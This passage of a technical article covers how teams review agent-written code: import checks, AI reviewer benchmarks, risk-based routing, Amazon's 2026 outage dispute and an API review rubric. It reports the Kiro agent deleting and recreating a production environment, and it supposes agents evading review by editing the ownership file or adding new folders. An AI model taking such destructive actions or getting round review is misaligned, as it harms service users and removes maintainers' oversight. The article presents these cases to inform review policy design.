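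The checker misses parts that a program loads by name while running, and dependencies that appear only in build files. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten such tools found, on average, 77% of the dependencies in the test code. An agent could also obey all three rules and still put the discount calculation in `web`, where nothing else can reuse it.

Teams can't turn every written rule into an automatic check. Ghimire and Damian searched agents' context files and found 357 sentences that state a dependency rule, but could check only 176 of them against the code. Some of the others name parts of the system that don't correspond to any folder. A team can rewrite such a rule in terms of folders or leave it to the reviewer.

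### Verify a rule before enforcing it

Of the 184 rules mentioned earlier, which came from the checkable sentences, 33 (18%) were already broken when somebody wrote them. For 26 of those 33, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. Many of these rules describe an architecture that the team is moving toward. One project told agents not to import `encoding/json`, a data-format package, in its business code, which already imported it in 107 places. If that team turned on a simple check of the whole codebase, every pull request would fail, including those that never touched the offending files. Developers would soon ignore the check or switch it off.

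The check can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the sentences into a form their import checker could use, and reviewed the translations by hand. The checker flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, but in 15 of these the translation didn't match the sentence or left out an exception. The checker also missed a violation in five of 40 rules it had passed.

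A team can guard against all of these problems before a new rule starts blocking merges:

1. Run the rule on the existing code, read every violation it reports, and correct the rule if the report is wrong.
2. Add a forbidden import on purpose and confirm that the check fails.
3. List the genuine old violations as exceptions, and say whether the team plans to remove them.
4. Block only imports that aren't on the list.

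Ghimire and Damian likewise advise developers to mark which rules are goals and to state the current exceptions. Agents also learn from such a note that a migration is under way.

Such a check may catch few new violations, since the researchers confirmed only the 14 mentioned earlier. Five of those came from agent-assisted commits, which made up 23% of the total. Within the same project, agent-assisted commits had 2.6 times the odds of a violation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, and the researchers estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits. A better reason to run the check is that it uses almost no resources, while violations that get through tend to stay in the code.

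### AI reviewers as a further layer

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a pull request, often along with the rest of the repository, and posts comments on it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found that, of those with a recorded review, 59% had only agents as reviewers.

AI reviewers have the advantage of being able to comment on matters for which nobody has written a rule, but they're much less reliable than an import checker, even for ordinary bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 174 pull requests that had each introduced a bug somebody later fixed. The best systems found about a third of the bugs, and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful.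 A team that judges an AI reviewer by the quality of its comments could easily overlook how many bugs it misses.

Those systems ran on GPT-5.2 and older or smaller models, so current ones may do better. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide what gets merged.

### How well AI reviewers handle design

Design questions are harder for AI reviewers. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned each of 234 comments by human reviewers into a test that fails until somebody fixes the problem. They ran four AI reviewers on the same pull requests, gave each tool's comments to a coding agent, and ran the tests on the revised code. Pass rates ranged from 20% for OpenAI's Codex to 32% for Claude Code, and the four tools together covered 41.5% of the tests. The tools did worst on documentation and design, and none got above 27%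 on maintainability.

In one of the missed cases, a human reviewer wanted the code to detect its environment the same way the rest of the project does. A newcomer could not learn that convention from the diff.

Human reviewers score 100% on this benchmark because the tests come from their comments. A tool gets no credit for finding a real problem that the people overlooked. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful. The tools also wrote about robustness and testing more often than people did. So AI reviewers add something, but they don't replace the part of human review that deals with a project's own conventions.

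Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, tested design judgement more directly. They collected 79 cases from the kernel's memory-management code in which reviewers had raised a design trade-off and the final version changed as a result. In one, a patch cleared a large block of memory with a function that favours speed. Reviewers preferred a function that pauses regularly so that other tasks can run, although both clear the memory correctly.

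The best existing tool was Sashiko, an AI reviewer that the Linux Foundation built for the kernel. It raised 36% of the trade-offs, and 15% of its findings matched one, with half credit for partial matches. At those rates, if a project's reviewers would raise 20 design concerns, the tool would raise about seven of them, along with about 40 other findings. Some of those 40 might be valid points that no human made, but a person still has to read them all. Developers report that AI review hasn't shortened their review queues.

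Zhou and colleagues then gave an AI reviewer a searchable collection of past design decisions, extracted from 8,382 kernel discussions at a one-time cost of about $325. This raised the share of trade-offs found to 41%, and to 65% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. But the share of findings that matched a trade-off stayed at 19% in both cases. Access to a project's history evidently helps an AI reviewer notice design questions, but does much less to stop it from raising ones that reviewers didn't think worth mentioning.

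*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reported errors in correct code, even when given precise requirements. More detailed prompts could make this worse. A team that keeps adding instructions to its AI reviewer should therefore run it on some old pull requests that were fine and count the false alarms.

Merge rates are a poor substitute for these measurements. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45% of pull requests with only AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68% of those with only human reviewers. The difference may have little to do with the quality of the reviews, since maintainers may not bother to review changes they don't want.

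### Checking changes against recorded decisions

AI reviewers do much better when someone has written down what to check. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used 980 design records from 109 open-source projects. Each record is a short document that states a design decision and the reasons for it. A language model was given each record with the five most relevant snippets of code, and had to answer that the code complied, that it didn't, or that compliance couldn't be checked from code alone.

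Experts checked 305 of the answers. The four models were right in 83% to 91% of cases, even though all were small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card. The most accurate, Marco-o1, found 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real.

These figures probably overstate the models' performance. The experts read the models' answers and reasons before giving their own verdicts, which may have swayed them. A decision also counted as violated if the five snippets showed no trace of it, so some "violations" were only missing evidence. The models also examined whole projects, whereas a reviewer has to judge what one pull request changes.

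The pattern of mistakes helps in deciding what to delegate. About 42% of the misjudged decisions concerned infrastructure and deployment, and another 26% were broad principles without clear requirements. Marco-o1 also gave a firm verdict on nearly a third of the decisions that couldn't be judged from the code.

This suggests using an AI reviewer only to check whether the pull request breaks the decision in each design record that might apply, and to identify the lines that do so. "Can't tell from the code" should be an acceptable answer. A person then only has to look at the identified lines. If a decision is only about which parts of the code import which, an import checker is better because it gives the same answer every time and costs less to run.

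## Choosing which changes a person must review

However good its automated checks are, a team still has to decide which changes go to which reviewer and which go to none, a task called routing. Many projects do this without a written rule. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) studied open-source repositories with more than 500 stars and found no recorded review on 75% of pull requests by people and 58% of pull requests by agents. Someone may have read some of these changes without leaving a review, but nobody can tell which.

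A written policy can sort changes by who or what wrote them, the kind of task, the files and interfaces they touch, or the harm they would do if wrong.

### Who or what wrote the change

Routing changes to human review based on who wrote them is appealing because agents lack a long-standing colleague's knowledge of the project. A script can also identify Copilot's pull requests, since they come from a separate account.

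Other agents are harder to spot. Li and colleagues had to search for branch names beginning with `codex/` to find OpenAI's Codex, and for a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line to find Claude Code. Anyone can rename a branch or delete a line, and developers have a reason to do so if marked changes get extra scrutiny. DX's *AI pull request overview*, the guide to a tool that estimates how much of a pull request AI wrote, warns that a reading of 0% doesn't prove nobody used AI. The criterion also does little to narrow down which changes need review once agents write most of the code, as they already do at Anthropic.

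It would still be worth some effort if agents' changes were clearly riskier than people's. Ferdous and colleagues made the most direct comparison for public APIs. They ran their detector of breaking changes on Python projects in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. They kept only pull requests for features, bug fixes, performance work, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and chores (routine maintenance), which left 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by people.

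They counted patches, meaning the edits to one file in one commit. Removing tests, examples and other non-essential files left 23,333 patches by agents and 36,991 by people. The table shows the share of patches with at least one potential breaking change.

| Kind of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
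| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Overall, agents broke interfaces less than half as often as people. The gap was narrower when measured by pull request, at 11.3% for agents and 21.18% for people. The share of patches that broke an interface ranged from 2.62% for Codex to 5.10% for Claude Code, and every agent did better than the human average.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that agents are more careful.

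The people's pull requests were far larger than the agents', with about 36 patches each against five. Their breaking changes were also more concentrated, with around ten patches per affected pull request against one or two. Features must account for at least 85% of the people's patches, because the overall rate is 7.40% and no other kind of task has a rate above 5.32%. A few big redesigns, some perhaps planned for a new major version, could therefore have raised the human figure. Ferdous and colleagues give no confidence intervals that would show by how much.

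The detector covers only Python, analyzes only the form of the code, and sometimes mistakes private functions for public ones. The agents also date from August 2025 or earlier. Still, the data don't support a policy of checking every agent's change for broken interfaces while exempting people's changes.

### What kind of task it was

Ferdous and colleagues recommend stricter review when agents do maintenance, and their figures for refactoring and chores support this. Refactoring could plausibly cause problems because it involves moving and renaming things that outside code may use. Reviewers already seem to treat some tasks as safer than others. In Li and colleagues' data, reviewers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with about 65% of its pull requests overall.

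The split between building and maintaining is less clear than the recommendation implies. Ferdous and colleagues group performance work with features and fixes, but agents doing performance work broke interfaces more than four times as often as people did. The 9.35% figure for chores is also uncertain. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts only 896 chores among 33,549 agent pull requests in all languages. Python projects supply about a fifth of the dataset, so the figure may rest on about 200 pull requests.

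A bigger problem for routing is that the labels often depend on text the agent wrote. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) reports that AIDev takes the label from a standard prefix in the title, such as `perf`, without further checks, and uses a language model to label the rest. Li and colleagues gave their model the title and description, but not the code. If the agent in the `parcel` example titles its pull request "fix: apply negotiated discounts", the change goes into the safest category in the table, even though it adds a public function and puts a database query in the wrong place.

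Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Ferdous and colleagues, found in *Agentic Refactoring* that over 53% of agents' refactoring happens in commits that are mainly about something else. A rule that sends only changes labelled "refactor" to a reviewer would miss more than half of this refactoring.

Other studies find the same weakness. Annotators for *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) read pull requests, could assign several purposes to each, and found refactoring in 24.9% of the agents' changes. Li and colleagues allowed only one label per pull request and found refactoring in 3% to 10%, depending on the agent, but the two studies used different samples. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) identified 1,221 performance changes in a set where AIDev's labels marked only 340.

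People's labels aren't obviously better than agents'. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) compared patches for reported issues and found that human developers mixed refactoring into their patches more often than agents did. It makes sense to let labels add a reviewer but never remove one. A pull request titled "refactor" then gets an extra reviewer, and one titled "fix" still gets any review it would have had without that title.

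### Why the confidence score doesn't help

An agent's confidence in its own work may also be a poor basis for choosing which changes a person reviews. Ferdous and colleagues examined a confidence score in AIDev, which was between 8 and 10 for 99.9% of the agents' pull requests. Breaking changes appeared in 3.94% of patches with a score of 8, 3.96% of those with a 9, and 3.16% of those with a 10. They call this a "Confidence Trap" and warn against trusting confident agents.

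But the agents almost certainly didn't assign the score themselves. Li and colleagues assembled the dataset by searching GitHub for existing pull requests, without asking the agents anything. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which documents the dataset, lists no self-ratings by agents. Its only table of annotations contains a GPT model's classification of each pull request's purpose.

The documentation doesn't define the confidence field, but models that label data often return a confidence score. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini, which Li and colleagues also used for their task labels, sorted review comments into types and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Its ratings were similarly lopsided, with 96.4% at 8 or higher.

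A score of 10 therefore most likely means that the labelling model had high confidence in its label for a pull request, such as "bug fix". The paper's finding about confidence doesn't hold, because it compares breaking changes with the confidence of a model that didn't write them. Whether agents can detect when they have broken an interface is still unknown.

### Which files and interfaces it touches

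The diff shows which files a change touches, even if the change's title is inaccurate. Many projects keep an ownership file, which maps folders to the people who must approve changes in them. For example, a change to the pricing code goes to someone who knows pricing, whether an agent or a colleague wrote it.

Folders are only a rough guide to risk, though. The owner has to review even a corrected typo in a comment if the file is in a listed folder, while a harmful change in an unlisted folder can go unreviewed. An agent can also bypass review, perhaps unintentionally, by putting new code in a new folder.

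Triggers based on interfaces are more precise because they respond to how a change affects the system's structure. An API comparison tool can flag any change to the public API for review, and an import checker can flag a change that makes one part of the system depend on another. Changes to the data schema, which is the layout of stored data (such as the columns in a database table), are also a useful trigger.

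A person should review schema changes because reverting the code may not undo them. Suppose an agent replaces `parcel`'s column for percentage discounts with one that can also hold flat amounts. After a day of new entries, the old code can no longer read the table correctly, and some entries have no equivalent in the old format. Before merging the change, someone has to plan how to reverse it.

These triggers miss changes in behaviour, such as `quote` returning cents. An ownership file that covers the pricing folder would catch that change, which is a good reason to use both.

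### How much harm it could do

The benefit of reviewing a change is roughly the chance that it's wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the harm the mistake would do. In Ferdous and colleagues' data, the chance of a broken interface varies by a factor of about two depending on the author, and about three depending on the agent's kind of task. Harm varies far more. A wrong shipping price in a few hundred shops could easily do a thousand times the damage of a wrong sentence in the documentation. The choice of which changes to review should therefore depend mostly on how much harm a mistake would do.

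Nobody knows in advance how much harm a bad change will do, so companies usually estimate it by ranking systems in tiers, with payments and ordering at the top. The tiers can understate the harm, because a team that dislikes delays has a reason to rank its own system low, and a minor system can bring down a major one that depends on it.

Tiers also tend to measure immediate damage. `get_discount` would never cause an outage, and the database call in `pricing` works today. It is better to judge changes to architecture and public APIs by how hard they will be to reverse once other people's code or stored data depends on them.

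### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

A dispute about Amazon in March 2026 shows how easily people confuse choosing changes for review by who wrote them with choosing them by the harm they could cause. On March 2, the company's shopping site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and on March 5, an outage of nearly six hours kept customers from completing purchases. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders in the first incident and 6.3 million in the second.

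The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting about the reliability of Amazon's site. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. In it, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Other outlets repeated the rule as fact, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

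Amazon published a correction on its own site, and its spokespeople answered further questions from reporters. The accounts differ on these points:

| Point | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need it | They don't, and the company introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| AI's part in the outages | A factor in a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
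| The meeting | A "deep dive" that staff were asked to attend, though it's normally optional | A routine weekly review |

Amazon says that in the one incident involving an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Some of the disagreement is about scope, since the briefing note covered several months and Amazon's correction covers a few incidents in one week. But Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, so the company may not have settled on a cause.

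The Financial Times also pointed to an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. In December 2025, engineers let the Kiro coding agent change a cost calculator, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this an extremely limited event in parts of mainland China. The incident was unrelated to the March outages, which affected only the retail business.

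Amazon's public statement directly conflicts with the note on the sign-off rule. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. The note may have described a proposal or one group's practice, and there isn't enough evidence to cite the rule as established Amazon policy.

Several outlets describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes Treadwell on adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. Engineers working on these systems reportedly need extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. According to a Business Insider passage quoted on Hacker News, changes need two reviewers. The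 reset selects changes by the system they affect, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote them, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial of special rules for AI.

The reset is also the better design. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes relies on engineers to declare the assistance, and it exempts senior engineers, who can also misjudge an agent's work. The wiki incident involved no AI-written code, so the rule would have applied only if the engineer counted reading an AI tool's advice as assistance. A rule based on the affected system wouldn't have depended on the engineer declaring it.

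Neither rule helps if a change skips approval. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation among the causes Treadwell identified. A routing policy needs a technical block on merging and deploying unapproved changes, or people in a hurry will go around it.

### A sample policy for `parcel`

A small project can combine an ownership file with a few triggers. In an invented format, `parcel`'s ownership file might read:

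```
pricing/          pricing owner
storage/          storage owner
review-policy/    two maintainers
```

The last folder holds the ownership file, the architecture rules and their lists of exceptions. Scripts add reviewers when a trigger fires:

| Trigger | Who must review |
|---|---|
| The public surface changes | API owner |
| One part imports another for the first time | Owners of both parts |
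| The data schema changes | Storage owner, who also approves a plan for undoing it |
| The title or label mentions refactoring, chores or performance | Any maintainer |
| A check behind one of these triggers could not run | Whoever would review if it had fired |
| None of the above, and no owner listed | Nobody, but a maintainer reads one in ten at random |

A team that isn't ready to merge any change unread can require one ordinary approval for changes in the last row. The scripts should use the policy on the main branch, not the copy in the pull request. Otherwise, an agent that edits the ownership file could remove its own reviewer.

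The original discount fix now reaches the right reviewers despite its harmless title. Its new public function requires review by the API owner, and its new import requires review by the owners of `pricing` and `storage`. If `quote` starts returning cents, no trigger fires, but the pricing owner still has to approve the change. A corrected comment in `pricing` would also go to that owner, unless a script confirms that the code is unchanged.

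The policy fails on the reordered list of carriers. If that code is in a folder without an owner, the change has a nine in ten chance of merging without anyone reading it, and a maintainer who does review it may not think about ordering. Once a shop complains, the team can add an owner for the folder.

Random reading can give a rough estimate of how many such changes get through, but only if maintainers read a lot of changes. If a maintainer reads 30 randomly chosen changes and finds none that needed review, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 changes, again with none that needed review. `parcel` may not reach that number for years, so its maintainers will learn more by working out, for each bug users report, which trigger should have caught it.

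## Questions to ask about a public API change

Routing sends a public API change to the API owner, who has to decide whether the project should support it for years. Kubernetes (open-source software for running programs across many machines), .NET, Google and Rust make this decision constantly and publish the rules their reviewers follow. A rubric drawn from these documents is based on long practice, but the documents give no figures on how many bad APIs the reviews prevent.

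### Who decides, and when

The .NET team decides on new public APIs before anyone submits the code. A contributor files an issue with a sketch of the API and sample code that uses it, and a central group of experts reviews the proposal. The team introduced this process publicly in Microsoft's *API review process for .NET Core* (2015). When the group approves a proposal, a reviewer posts the exact names and types in the issue, and the later pull request must match them. *dotnet/runtime Code Review*, a set of instructions for AI reviewers in .NET's main repository, makes this a blocking check. If a pull request adds a public method without an approved issue, the author has to get approval or make the method internal, so only the library can use it.

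Kubernetes is more flexible about timing. According to Kubernetes (2024), its API Governance group has the final say on individual APIs. The group's lead, Jordan Liggitt, explains in Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2026) that reviewers get involved either at the design stage or when the code is submitted. If a proposal spells out the API, reviewers later only have to check that the code matches. If it doesn't, the team may have to restructure finished code. An early version of the process, still available from Kubernetes, allowed about six weeks from request to decision.

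Google and Rust let people try an API before making the binding decision. Google's *API Design Review FAQ* makes review optional for alpha releases, which are limited to a known set of users, and mandatory from beta on. Rust adds new standard-library functions as "unstable", so only users who opt in can call them. Rust's *The feature lifecycle* recommends sending the library API team a short proposal before adding a function. Rust's *Stabilizing features* requires the team to complete a final comment period before the function becomes stable. Once it is stable, nobody can remove it, because the standard library has no separate version number to raise. For changes to the language itself, Rust's *Stabilize a feature* requires full consensus in the language team because stabilization is irreversible.

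Google also lets a director or vice-president overrule its reviewers, but they must explicitly choose to put a deadline or engineering effort ahead of the design. In a small project, one maintainer could have that power and record the reason in the pull request.

An agent's bug fix fits badly into all four processes because it arrives with a finished public method that nobody proposed, and working code is tempting to approve. The .NET rule is the easiest for a small team to copy. The team merges the fix with everything new kept internal and discusses any public version in a separate issue. Agents can still help by drafting the proposal. *API Proposal Skill*, .NET's instructions for agents that do this, requires a working prototype first, because reviewers can't otherwise verify that a design works.

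### The rubric

A review starts from the list of public items, so that list must be accurate. Microsoft's *Developer and AI Code Reviewer* (2025), a post with advice on agent-written .NET code, warns that AI may accidentally edit the generated files that list a library's public API. Such an edit could hide a new method from the reviewer or show one that doesn't exist. A script should therefore regenerate the list for every pull request and fail if the result differs from the submitted file.

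The rubric has nine questions. An answer is good if the author supplies evidence the reviewer can check. If the evidence is missing, the answer is weak and the pull request is put on hold.

| Question | Failure it targets | Evidence the author must supply | Answer that blocks the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Need:** who outside the project needs this? | The team supports something nobody uses | A user's request, and sample code that calls the addition | Only the fix itself or its tests need it |
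| **Visibility:** could it stay internal? | Code becomes public for convenience | The outside code that has to call it directly | The fix works just as well with it internal |
| **Consistency:** does it follow the API's existing names and patterns? | Users have to learn two ways of doing one thing | The most similar existing items, and a reason for each difference | One concept gets a second name or pattern without a reason |
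| **Exposed types:** which types does it show to users? | The team can no longer change its own working data | Every type in the new signatures, with its public fields | One of them is a type the team needs to change freely |
| **Existing callers:** what changes for someone who only upgrades? | Defaults, results or errors change silently | Old and new behaviour side by side | An existing call behaves differently, and nobody has approved the break |
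| **Subclasses:** what happens to outside code that extends or implements it? | That code stops compiling, or the library bypasses it | A small subclass written for the last release, run against the new code | The subclass must change, or its methods no longer run |
| **Growth:** how could the team extend it later? | The next request forces a breaking change | One likely request, and how the API would accommodate it | The likely request would break existing calls |
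| **Migration:** what do current users have to do, and by when? | Users discover a removal or change by failing | The replacement, the notice, and the earliest release that may drop the old form | Users have to act, but have no notice or no working replacement |
| **Documentation:** could someone use it correctly from the documentation alone? | Users infer the rules from what the code happens to do | Text covering units, defaults and errors, with an example | The text is missing or contradicts the code |

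The questions also apply to things that people don't always think of as APIs. Kubernetes, for example, reviews command-line flags, configuration files and the way its programs store data. Liggitt notes that these have narrower audiences, which allows more flexibility.

### Whether to add it, and whether to make it public

Rust's process begins with the problem a user is having, because people often ask for help with a solution they've already chosen when a better one exists. Another question in its guidance is whether a separate package could provide the feature. Convenience functions, which only shorten something users can already do, are somewhat suspect under this guidance because too many make the documentation hard to navigate, even though each may be pleasant to use.

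The .NET instructions likewise tell reviewers to challenge every addition with "Do we need this?" and to ask for real customer scenarios. The rules are derived from more than 43,000 maintainer comments, so maintainers apparently do raise this question in practice.

The Microsoft post says AI may make more methods public than a project needs and tends to add layers of abstraction. In one of its examples, a reviewer tells Copilot not to write an interface for a type called `TokenCredential`, which is already abstract, so others can supply their own version. The post is useful as a list of things to look for, but it is poor evidence of how common they are, because it gives no counts and one commenter says its author acknowledged that AI wrote it.

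Keeping an addition internal is usually safer, since Microsoft's *Change rules for compatibility* allows developers to make a type public at any time but not to hide it again. But users who can't reach a useful function may copy it or use language features to get around the restriction. Under the same rules, the .NET team may refuse to change even internal types if popular libraries depend on them. Reviewers therefore shouldn't automatically reject making an addition public, and a user's request with sample code is enough to justify it.

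### Names and exposed types

Google calls its earlier decisions "precedent" and generally expects new APIs to follow them. For example, a field for a creation time is always named `create_time`, and every API should split long lists into pages in the same way. Developers can depart from a standard, but they have to explain why in a comment and mark the departure so that others don't copy it. That comment is a good model for the evidence in the consistency question, because the next agent to read the code will also see it.

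Names are part of an API's contract, even when changing them looks cosmetic. C# callers can pass arguments by parameter name, so renaming a parameter, or just changing a capital letter, can break their code. In one .NET review, a contributor had called a parameter `result` when the approved name was `value`, and the build failed. Agents also produce names that are reasonable individually but inconsistent with each other. The Microsoft post gives `WithHostPort` and `WithBrowserPort` as an example that a reviewer should check against the project's standards.

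Exposed types are easier to overlook, because a signature with one unfamiliar type looks harmless. Once `RetryState` is in a public signature, its public fields are part of the API too. Kubernetes avoids this problem by keeping two sets of data structures. According to its guide to changing an API, users see only the versioned set, while the project's own code uses an internal set and converts between the two. The team can then reorganise the internal set to suit the code. Two sets would be excessive for `parcel`, but the reviewer can ask whether a new function could accept and return simple values or types that are already public.

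### What existing callers and subclasses will notice

A default value applies to every caller that doesn't specify one. Google's *Backwards compatibility* forbids changing defaults within a major version, as do Microsoft's rules. Adding an option can have the same effect as changing a default. Suppose a service has always returned a full list, and a developer adds an optional page size with a default of 50. Old programs weren't written to request more pages, so they treat the first 50 entries as the whole list.

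Errors are also part of the contract. Microsoft allows a method to throw a more specific exception (an error that calling code can catch), because code that catches the general kind will still catch it. It also allows new exceptions that only new kinds of call can trigger, and changes to the wording of error messages. It does not allow almost any other new exception. Reviewers can use these rules as they stand, but a project should say whether it also allows changes to message text, because a tool that agents use could easily have callers that read the messages.

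The projects disagree on other points. Microsoft lets an ordinary method accept a wider range of values than before, while Kubernetes says developers may not tighten or relax validation of the settings users submit. Google permits new values in an existing list of options, with caution if the service returns them to users, but Kubernetes treats this as an incompatible change.

The .NET and Kubernetes rules disagree mostly because they differ in who else receives the value. In .NET, a number passed to an ordinary method goes no further than that method. Kubernetes stores what users submit, and other programs read it later, so a newly valid value can reach code that has never had to handle it. Microsoft likewise forbids widening a method's accepted range if outside developers can override the method, because their versions may not handle the new values. The author of a change should therefore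 list everything that will receive a value, as well as everything that supplies it.

Reviewers should ask separately whether the change breaks outside code that overrides the library's methods. Adding a required method to a public interface breaks every class that implements it. An API comparison tool can usually detect that, but not whether the library has stopped calling a method people override. The .NET instructions require a new overridable method to work with subclasses that don't override it yet, and to behave just like the older methods it stands in for. Confirming this requires a test with an actual subclass.

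Google's standard for behaviour is what "most reasonable developers would expect", which a reviewer will sometimes misjudge. Writing down the old and new behaviour at least means someone made the choice knowingly.

### Room to grow, and a way to leave

Liggitt says many of his group's questions are about the future, especially how a team will later change what it wants to add now. The group assumes it will make mistakes and tries to leave ways to correct them.

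An invented object in the Kubernetes guide illustrates the cost of leaving too little room. The object has a text field, `param`, and users now want to supply several values. The team can't replace the field with a list, since old programs still send and read `param`. It has to add a second field, `params`, and keep both:

1. If an old program sends only `param`, the server copies the value into `params` as a one-item list.
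2. If an old program clears `param`, the server must clear `params` as well.
3. New programs have to send both fields. Otherwise the server can't always distinguish a new program from an old one that is clearing the field it knows.

A single list field would have been enough if someone had predicted the request. For language features, Rust's *Stabilization report template* asks authors which later changes the decision rules out and how the team knows it isn't accidentally committing to parts that remain unstable.

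Asking a coding agent how an API might grow can backfire, because the agent may add interfaces and options for needs that never arise, and each one enlarges the public API. According to Rust's guidance, an overly general API is hard to use for common tasks and hard to maintain. The rubric therefore requires one likely request and a sentence or two on how the API would handle it, with no extra code.

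When a team needs to withdraw part of a public API, it should introduce the replacement first. A maintainer quoted in the .NET instructions asks for two pull requests, one that introduces the new API and another that removes the old check and documents the breaking change.

The Rust project requires unusually strong evidence about who will be affected. If stabilising a feature breaks existing code, the stabilisation report must link to results from Crater, a tool that builds large numbers of public Rust packages with the changed compiler, and to the fixes the team has sent to affected projects. Small libraries have no equivalent tool, but an agent can search public code for callers and draft fixes for them. The search won't find users whose code is private, so they still need a notice.

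Documentation is easy to postpone, and the Microsoft post lists missing documentation of public APIs among the common faults in AI-generated code. At Google, when a reviewer asks the author to explain something, the author puts the explanation in the API's own comments, because users are likely to have the same question. This matters more when the author is an agent, because its reply in a review thread can sound fine and never reach anyone who uses the library.

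### A retry fix that enlarges the API

Suppose a courier company publishes `CourierClient`, a C# library that online shops use to book deliveries through the company's web service. When the service is busy, it replies with the number of seconds to wait. The library ignores that number, retries three times within a second, and then throws a `ServiceBusyException`. A shop reports that its bookings fail at busy times, and a maintainer assigns the issue to an AI agent.

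The agent makes the library wait as long as the service asks. It also changes these lines, where a minus sign marks old code and a plus sign marks new code:

```
 public class CourierClient
+    public virtual Task<Response> SendWithRetryAsync(
+        Request request, RetryState state)

-internal class RetryState
+public class RetryState

 public class ClientOptions
-    public TimeSpan Timeout { get; set; } = TimeSpan.FromSeconds(30);
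+    public TimeSpan Timeout { get; set; } = TimeSpan.FromSeconds(100);
```

Each edit has an understandable cause. The agent's tests are in a separate project, which can't call internal methods, so the agent made the new method public. C# doesn't allow a public method to take a parameter of an internal type, so `RetryState` had to become public too. In one test, the service specifies a 60-second wait, which the old 30-second limit on the whole call would have cut short.

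The tests pass. The API comparison tool reports a new method and a new type, both compatible, and recommends raising the version from 4.2.0 to 4.3.0. It reports nothing about the timeout, because the setting's name and type have not changed.

The API owner works through the rubric:

| Question | Answer for the agent's change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The shop asked for bookings that succeed, and no user has asked to control retries. Only the agent's tests call the new method from outside. | Blocks |
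| Visibility | The method can be private, since `BookAsync`, the existing method for booking a delivery, is its only caller in the library. | Blocks |
| Consistency | The name fits, but no other method makes the caller pass in the library's working data. The author gives no reason. | Blocks |
| Exposed types | `RetryState` holds the attempt number and the time of the next try. The team needs to change both freely. | Blocks |
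| Existing callers | If the service stops responding, a call now lasts 100 seconds instead of 30. | Blocks |
| Subclasses | Some shops override the existing `SendAsync` method to log each request. The new method contacts the service directly, so their logging stops. | Blocks |
| Growth | The team may want one retry limit shared by several calls. That would mean changing `RetryState` and breaking code that uses it. | Blocks |
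| Migration | A shop that relies on the 30-second limit must now set it explicitly, and the pull request includes no notice. | Blocks |
| Documentation | The new method has none, and the text for `Timeout` still gives 30 seconds. | Blocks |

The timeout is the most harmful of these changes. A shop's checkout page might try a second courier if the first doesn't answer within 30 seconds, while its web server cuts off any page after 60. Before the upgrade, a customer waits half a minute and then gets a delivery from the second courier. After the upgrade, the server cuts off the page before the library times out, and the customer sees an error even though the shop's developers haven't changed their own code.

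Nine blocking answers don't require nine comments, because most of them come from the agent's decision to test the retry code directly. The API owner sends back three requests:

- Keep the retry code private, and test it through `BookAsync`.
- Send every attempt through `SendAsync`.
- Leave the default timeout at 30 seconds.

### The revised change

In the agent's second version, `RetryState` is internal again and the new method is private. In outline, it works like this:

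```
private RetryAsync(request):
    up to three retries:
        send the request through SendAsync
        if the service accepts it, return the response
        if the requested wait fits in the remaining time, wait
        otherwise throw ServiceBusyException
    if every try fails, throw ServiceBusyException
```

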